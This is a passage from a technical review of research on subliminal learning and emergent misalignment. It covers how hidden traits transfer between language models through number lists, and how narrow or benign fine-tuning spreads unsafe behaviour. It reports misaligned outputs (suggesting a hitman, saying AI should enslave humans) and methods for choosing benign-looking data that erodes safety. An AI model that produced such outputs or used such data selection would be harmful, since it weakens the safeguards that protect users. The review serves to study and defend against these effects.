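In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the alignment lasts beyond the first step. They trained 100 students on three extra outputs, and the students reached an average accuracy of 55.28%. At every step, they compared the imitation gradient with the gradient of the ordinary loss on digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was 0.0075. For a network with about 270,000 parameters, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.002. The alignment was therefore weak but stronger than expected by chance, and it accumulated over the run.

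They then tested whether the alignment caused the learning. Whenever the inner product was positive, they removed the part of the imitation gradient that pointed along the digit gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the aligned part matters, but the test is biased towards that result because it removed the components that helped digit learning and kept those that hurt it. That would have reduced learning even if the two kinds had cancelled on average. Removing both would be a fairer test.

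Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, a proposed defence that penalises early changes in the student's outputs and then relaxes the penalty. The defence reduced the alignment in the first epoch but lowered the final accuracy only to 48.97%.

Zhang and Chen tested the size of the effect as well as its direction. They trained a network on both digits and clothing, then made a teacher that confused trousers with sandals. The student imitated only the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. From the gradients, they calculated the fraction of the teacher's displacement that these outputs could reveal, counting only the part that affects the confusion. For a network with four hidden units, this fraction was 0.45, with a standard error of 0.17. The trained students made the error 0.41 times as often as their teachers (standard error 0.16), which agrees with the calculation, though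 both uncertainties are wide. In convolutional networks, both numbers were practically zero. Simulated quantum networks, the paper's main subject, passed on nearly all of the error.

### A prompted teacher has not moved

The theorem doesn't directly apply to the cat experiment. The teacher has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its system prompt, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem would help only if some small change to the parameters affected the outputs in roughly the same way as the prompt.

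Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, identify such a change. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to alter its behaviour. Blank and colleagues used the average shift that the cat prompt caused in the teacher's activations as the vector. When they added it to an unprompted model, the model produced lists that passed on the trait. Removing it from the prompted teacher nearly eliminated the transfer. The students' activations had shifted in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

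This account is related to the theorem. Let $v$ be the steering vector and $J_a$ the gradients of the outputs with respect to the activations. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J_a v$, so the imitation loss pushes the student's activations in the direction $J_a^\top J_a v$. By the same argument as before, the inner product of this push with $v$ is $\lVert J_a v \rVert^2$, which is never negative. Blank and colleagues found a small, consistent component of the gradients along the steering vector. Their students even learned random vectors, which had no recognisable effect on behaviour.

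The steering account also helps predict which preferences transfer. Among 16 animals, students tended to prefer those whose vectors had most strongly changed the untrained model's favourite. But the account doesn't explain the digit experiment. When Blank and colleagues trained only the digit network's biases, which amounts to adding fixed vectors, the student stayed near chance.

Hadley and Gultepe dispute that the account covers prompted teachers. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of steered teachers copied the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. The two studies compared different vectors, however. Blank and colleagues used the shift that the prompt caused while the model was writing numbers, while Hadley and Gultepe derived their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats". A student could therefore have copied the first vector without resembling the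 second. This difference doesn't explain why a steering vector that Hadley and Gultepe trained directly on a prompted teacher's lists failed to produce the trait.

They also added random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it. The theorem requires only that the two models have the same gradients, and accidental connections contribute to those gradients as much as meaningful ones do.

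### Shared prompts and shared starts

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer depends heavily on the system prompt. They trained one Qwen student on a wolf-loving teacher's lists, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% with an empty system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt preserved most of the effect, while applying them everywhere except that word removed it.

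The tangent kernel offers a partial explanation. A layer contributes more to the kernel when its inputs in training and testing are similar. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so a shared system prompt produces the same activations whether it is followed by a list of numbers or a question about animals. But the trait hardly transferred when the shared system prompt was gibberish, so shared text isn't enough.

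In language models, the transfer of a trait also depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point, though perhaps not entirely. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen models of several sizes on lists from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student of the same size named the cat in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0%, while the four other sizes changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found a small effect across model families. After training on a million of Qwen's lists, a Llama student named the cat in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before.

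Li and colleagues expected varied inputs to help transfer in language models, as noise had in experiments with digits. Qwen students expressed the cat preference in 90.8% of answers when the teacher had continued number lists, 63.1% when it had responded to random words, and 34.3% when it had answered medical questions. But the medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, so either their lack of variety or their subject might explain the weaker transfer.

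### LoRA, optimisers and the amount of data

The digit networks learned with full training and plain SGD, as the theorem suggests they should. In June 2026, two studies reported that language models did not transfer preferences under full fine-tuning. They disagreed about SGD. Feng and colleagues revisited both questions in November, with larger datasets:

| Training choice | Nief and colleagues | Blank and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
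|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | No transfer | No transfer | Almost none from 25,800 lists, strong from 500,000 |
| Plain SGD | Transfer | No transfer, even at a similar loss to Adam | Transfer from 100,000 different lists, none from 10,000 repeated ones |
| LoRA rank | Strongest at intermediate ranks | Transfer at ranks 8, 16 and 64 | Strongest at the lowest ranks |

Blank and colleagues attribute SGD's failure to a small fraction of parameters with very large gradients. In an SGD step, these gradients outweigh the weak component along the steering vector, while Adam scales them down. Blank and colleagues tried the settings that had worked for Nief and colleagues but couldn't reproduce the transfer.

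Nief and colleagues called the effect a LoRA artefact because it vanished under full fine-tuning and was strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at intermediate ranks, then showed that it came from using the same learning rate for every rank. The lowest ranks need a much higher learning rate, so training had barely changed those models. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, the student named the cat in 87% of answers after rank-1 training on 25,800 lists, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning.

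A low rank restricts what the student can learn, so Feng and colleagues suspected that other restrictions would have the same effect. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student never named the cat. When they added a penalty on the size of the LoRA matrices' entries, the student named the cat in about 80% of answers. Such restrictions, known as regularisation, usually limit how much fine-tuning changes a model's other behaviour, but here the penalty amplified an unwanted change.

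Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so these figures show how strong the transfer can be rather than how strong it usually is. When they instead chose the rates at which students best predicted unseen lists, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but it was weak at every rank for owls and dogs.

### How much the first-order account explains

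The theorem assumes that the student sees the teacher's full output, but most of these students saw only the tokens that the teacher happened to choose. Let $\pi$ be the student's probabilities, $q$ the teacher's, and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 for the chosen token $y$. The residual splits into two parts:

$$\pi - e_y = (\pi - q) + (q - e_y)$$

The first part carries the trait. The second is sampling noise, which averages to zero over many different lists but not over repeats of the same lists. Its average is about seven times smaller with 500,000 lists than with 10,000. This could explain why SGD worked with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 repeated ones over the same number of steps.

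Noise may also explain part of the benefit of regularisation. Even an exactly linear model can fit the noise in every training example if it has enough parameters, while a model with fewer parameters or a penalty has to average over examples. One fully fine-tuned student, which acquired a preference for owls from a million lists, is consistent with this explanation. Its weight change was spread over nearly 2,000 directions, but when Feng and colleagues kept only the eight strongest directions in each matrix and scaled them up to the original size, the student still named the owl in 86% of answers.

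However, two later experiments by Feng and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a fixed kernel. Both used teachers that had acquired their trait through fine-tuning, so $\delta$ wasn't zero. One teacher had learned to count letters, and students learned some of this skill from its answers to ordinary instructions. Students trained with LoRA improved by about the same amount at ranks from 1 to 128, while students trained with full fine-tuning improved about half as much.

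The other teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Its students trained on its full next-token probabilities for about 90,000 number lists, which removed sampling noise. The habit transferred best at ranks 3 to 8. It didn't transfer at any learning rate under full fine-tuning, although the fully fine-tuned students matched the teacher's probabilities just as closely.

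A fixed kernel doesn't obviously explain this difference. If LoRA approximately preserves the kernel, as Malladi and colleagues argued, it should transfer a trait about as well as full fine-tuning, but their guarantee doesn't cover ranks this low. Adam's rescaling could also affect the two methods differently. The theorem shows only that the first SGD step won't move the student away from the teacher. It doesn't determine how large the trait will be once the student has learned to match the teacher's numbers, and many different weight changes can produce the same match.

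## Changes that spread from a few fine-tuning examples

The students of the cat-loving teacher acquired a preference that never appeared in their lists of numbers. Fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour that the examples show in only one narrow setting. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't point them out. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and it asserted that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They saw nothing similar after training on secure code, or on the same insecure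 code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching.

In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called "weird generalization". They fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, even when the question had nothing to do with birds. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for both cases in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They argue that in the lazy regime, where gradients hardly change, a few examples can't change a model locally unless its gradients have a special structure.

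### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues measure spillover on an evaluation population, a set of inputs whose outputs the developer didn't mean to change. It is half the average squared change in the outputs:

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x;\hat\theta) - f(x;\theta_0) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the parameters after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning tangent space consists of all weighted sums of the training examples' output gradients at $\theta_0$. Every step of gradient descent is such a sum, so in the lazy regime the parameters move almost entirely within this space. The population tangent kernel describes how the evaluation outputs respond:

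$$K_{\text{eval}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_0(x)^\top J_0(x)\big]$$

It has one row and one column per parameter, whereas the ordinary tangent kernel compares inputs. For a displacement $v$, the number $v^\top K_{\text{eval}}\, v$ is the average squared change in the evaluation outputs, to first order. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ comes from the direction in the fine-tuning tangent space that affects those outputs least:

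$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v} \frac{v^\top K_{\text{eval}}\, v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

For squared loss, Awasthi and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Spill} \ge c \left( \frac{\gamma\, \lVert r_0 \rVert}{\alpha\, \sigma_{\max}} \right)^2$$

Here $r_0$ is the initial residual on the training examples, $\alpha$ is a fixed multiplier on the model's outputs (it can be 1), $\sigma_{\max}$ is the operator norm of the matrix of training gradients, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. Fitting the examples requires moving the parameters a distance of at least about $\lVert r_0 \rVert / (\alpha\sigma_{\max})$. Each unit of that distance changes the evaluation outputs by at least $\gamma$ in root mean square.

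In a nonlinear model, the gradients change as the parameters change, so the proof also requires the initial residual to be small. The largest residual it allows scales with the fourth power of the smallest singular value of the training gradients. Near-duplicate examples make that singular value small, so a few of them can stop the theorem from applying to a dataset.

### The proof for a single example

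With one training example and one output, the argument takes two lines. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output and $r$ the amount by which it must rise. In a linear model, gradient descent finds the shortest displacement that fits:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{r\, g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

The output on another input with gradient $h$ then changes by $r\,(h \cdot g) / \lVert g \rVert^2$. This is kernel regression with a single training point. The change is zero only if $h$ is orthogonal to $g$.

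Suppose $g = (3, 4)$ and $r = 1$. The displacement is $(0.12, 0.16)$, with length 0.2. The resulting change is $0.6$ for an input with gradient $(5, 0)$, $-0.8$ for one with gradient $(0, -5)$, and $0$ for one with gradient $(4, -3)$. The average squared change is 0.33, which equals $\gamma^2 r^2 / \lVert g \rVert^2$. So for one example, the bound is exact apart from the constant.

Exact orthogonality to a whole population is unlikely in a model that uses the same parameters for everything. But two high-dimensional vectors can easily be almost orthogonal, and then the guaranteed spillover is tiny. Awasthi and colleagues call the spillover "unavoidable", which is true for any $\gamma$ above zero, but whether it is noticeable depends on the size of $\gamma$, which they did not measure in a language model.

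### Moving less, and training on more

In the example, a penalty that keeps the parameters close to their starting values reduces the side effect and the intended change by the same proportion. If it halves the displacement, the output for the first input rises by 0.3 instead of 0.6 and the training output rises by 0.5 instead of 1, so the side effect is still 60% of the intended change. With several training examples, a penalty also changes which of them the model fits best, but it does not change the gradients at the starting point.

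Keeping the output for another input unchanged can require a longer step. The displacement $(0, 0.25)$ fits the training example just as well as the shortest solution and doesn't change the output for the input with gradient $(5, 0)$, but it is 25% longer. It also lowers the output for the input with gradient $(4, -3)$ by 0.75, because a model with two parameters has very little room to fit the example without changing other outputs.

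Language models show a similar pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice in one domain and counted their unsafe answers in other domains. After they converted the percentages to positions on a normal curve, the rates for medical questions and for do-it-yourself questions fell close to a single line ($R^2 = 0.97$). Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along such a line, so when the unsafe behaviour spread less, the model had also learned less of it in the trained domain. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also reports that models can move the same distance in parameter space but generalise very differently.

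The slope of the line did depend on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. For medical advice, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. This makes sense if overlap matters, since frozen layers contribute nothing to the gradient inner product. However, they didn't measure gradients, and for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) the depth of the trained layers made almost no difference.

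The bound gets weaker as the training set grows, because $\gamma$ depends on the least harmful direction available. If the example had a third parameter that affected a second training example but none of the three evaluation inputs, moving that parameter would cause no spillover, so $\gamma$ would fall to zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Even so, the first training example would still change the other inputs exactly as before.

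The theorem assumes that the training outputs are far fewer than the parameters, which may not hold in experiments on emergent misalignment. If insecure-code answers average 100 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, then 6,000 answers have 30 billion logits. That is about as many as the parameters of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the models in which Betley and colleagues observed the effect. A useful bound for that experiment would need to use an average over directions rather than the minimum.

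### Tests on synthetic data

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea with linear models, two-layer networks and a model with a single attention layer. They pretrained each model on 5,000 inputs from two populations, A and B, each near a six-dimensional subspace. They then changed the labels of 32 inputs from A, fine-tuned on these for 50 steps, and measured how much the outputs on B changed. When the subspaces had no direction in common, the average squared change was 0.0026 for the linear model and 0.0062 for the attention model. When the subspaces were identical, the values were 0.156 and 0.149. The computed value of $\gamma$ rose with the change on B.

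In a second experiment, they made B more spread out, so that its inputs lay farther from the training examples, and spillover increased. They take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning mainly affects nearby inputs. The result does rule out plain distance as a predictor, but it was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the gradient is the input itself, so doubling an input doubles any change in its output.

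A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights made the attention model move much less, but spillover remained large when the subspaces overlapped strongly. All these runs used Adam, squared loss and synthetic data. Awasthi and colleagues call their account of emergent misalignment plausible and say that confirming it requires a study of real language models.

### Overlap with safety-sensitive directions

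Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, did measure a kind of overlap in language models. They wanted to know why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can make a model more willing to comply with dangerous requests. Their starting point is the Fisher information matrix $F$, the average of $g g^\top$ over safe answers, where $g$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new models on safety-related prompts is about

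$$\tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta$$

$F$ is the counterpart of $K_{\text{eval}}$ for a model that outputs probabilities. The Overlap Score applies it to the weight change that fine-tuning actually made, instead of to the least harmful direction. Springer and colleagues flatten the change in each weight matrix, shorten it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection $P$, and compute

$$\text{OS} = (P\,\Delta w)^\top F\, (P\,\Delta w)$$

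with $F$ estimated from 100 safe answers. They found that a few directions dominate $F$. Some of this concentration is built in, since 100 gradients can't give more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
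|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| GSM8K, 100 random maths problems | 1.38 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 random instructions | 1.76 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 2.68 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 1.77 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 2.07 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.92 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected instructions | 3.70 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.94 |
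| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.55 |

Llama with LoRA stayed at its original level of harmfulness after training on summaries or maths problems, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. For Qwen with LoRA, training on ordinary maths problems increased harmfulness more than training on the Alpaca examples selected to increase it.

With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was high for bad advice and openly harmful answers, and lower for the ordinary datasets. It missed the selected Alpaca instructions, which scored about the same as harmless data even though training on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. He and colleagues (2024) had found these instructions by comparing gradients directly, choosing examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that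 training on 100 examples chosen this way raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

The score also showed no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, so the original $F$ is a poor guide. The score has two other problems, which also apply to full fine-tuning. It grows with the square of the length of the weight change, so a high value may only mean that the weights changed a lot. It also requires the fine-tuned weights, so developers can use it as a warning before safety testing but not before training.

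However, safety may not have its own separate set of directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that it does not, and cites studies in which freezing safety-related parameters failed to keep a model safe. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also describes substantial overlap between the directions for safety and for general usefulness. If they do overlap, a high Overlap Score may be hard to avoid in any fine-tuning that teaches the model much.

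### How curvature can defeat a first-order check

Suppose the first fine-tuning gradient $g$ is orthogonal to every direction that matters for safety. A one-step calculation then predicts no harm. Springer and colleagues argue that this is false reassurance, because the gradient changes direction as training proceeds. With $H$ for the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the displacement after a short training time $t$ is

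$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\, H g + O(t^3)$$

The second term can point into the sensitive directions even if the first doesn't. Movement in those directions then grows as $t^2$. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, or as $t^4$, so doubling the training time $t$ multiplies it by 16. This could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

Suppose two parameters, $a$ and $s$, start at zero, and only $s$ affects safety. If the fine-tuning loss is $-a(1 + s)$, the first step changes only $a$. Once $a$ is positive, raising $s$ also lowers the loss, so $s$ grows to 0.005 by training time $t = 0.1$ and to 0.020 by $t = 0.2$.

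This kind of delayed effect can occur even when the kernel stays fixed. For example, suppose a linear model has two training examples, whose gradients with respect to $(a, s)$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, -2)$ and whose outputs start 2 and 1 below their targets. Under squared loss, their pushes on $s$ cancel exactly at first. The model learns the second example four times as fast, so that push fades sooner, and $s$ ends up at 0.75. A kernel calculation over the whole run would predict this, although the inner product for the first step is zero. A fixed kernel misses only the part of $H$ that comes from the curvature of the model's outputs.

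The evidence for the fourth-power law is incomplete. The published proof leaves an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so it doesn't establish the lower bound. Springer and colleagues also didn't compute $Hg$ for a language model, because it takes too much computation, and they measured harmfulness only after training, so they didn't track how it grew. Their experiments support a link between overlap and harm in full fine-tuning but don't test the curvature mechanism.

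### Why the changes fit together

Spillover and the Overlap Score are both sums of squares, so neither shows the direction of a change. A model that became slightly incoherent on every topic could have the same spillover as one that began to praise dictators. The harmfulness ratings don't show whether a model became broadly misaligned either, because Springer and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, which is a different failure. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests don't become broadly misaligned.

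A signed inner product could in principle explain the coherence if insecure code had larger inner products with harmful answers than with harmless ones. Reddy and colleagues tested part of this in two models already fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure examples with the gradients of each model's own misaligned answers. A randomly chosen insecure example had a gradient more similar to those of the misaligned answers than a randomly chosen secure example did 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% in a Mistral model. Because fine-tuning had already changed these models, the figures don't measure how similar the gradients were beforehand.

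Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured this spread at the first training step in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each of 75 groups of unrelated questions, Nadaf took the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, and computed the inner product of its gradient with the first Adam step. Training on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more than training on the same code presented as educational. The inner products correlated at about 0.8 with how far each group had moved after as many as 375 steps.

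But ordinary chat data also pushed in the misaligned direction, and its gradient had a higher cosine with the measure (0.023) than the gradient of insecure code did (0.019). Much of the correlation arose because some questions were easier to move than others, whatever the training data. When the fine-tuned models wrote their own answers, the ones trained on educational code were misaligned at least as often. A first-order calculation could therefore predict which questions would respond most, but not which dataset was dangerous.

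Nadaf's other experiments suggest that the spread depends on something the model learned before fine-tuning. Nadaf passed identical answers through the model after describing the speaker as reckless or careful, and recorded the difference in its activations. The differences for medicine, finance, sports and code lay largely in the same few directions. Adding these directions to the model before fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have prevented more than the spread.

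This fits the kernel account and supplies what the spillover bound leaves out. If answers about code and about marriage both depend on an internal representation of the speaker's character, their gradients share the part that passes through it, so training on one moves the other in a related direction. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao and Bau (2026) propose that behaviour spreads widely when fine-tuning alters a persona that many contexts share, and stays local when it alters a persona specific to one context.

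Examples' gradients can also overlap for reasons other than meaning, such as a shared format. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of Python code, like the training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written documents with relevant content did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did.

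The direction of the change also depends on the pretrained model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints from a pretraining run more misaligned and others slightly safer. A kernel computed at each checkpoint might predict the direction. The spillover bound can't, because it uses the squared change and so counts shifts in either direction as spillover.
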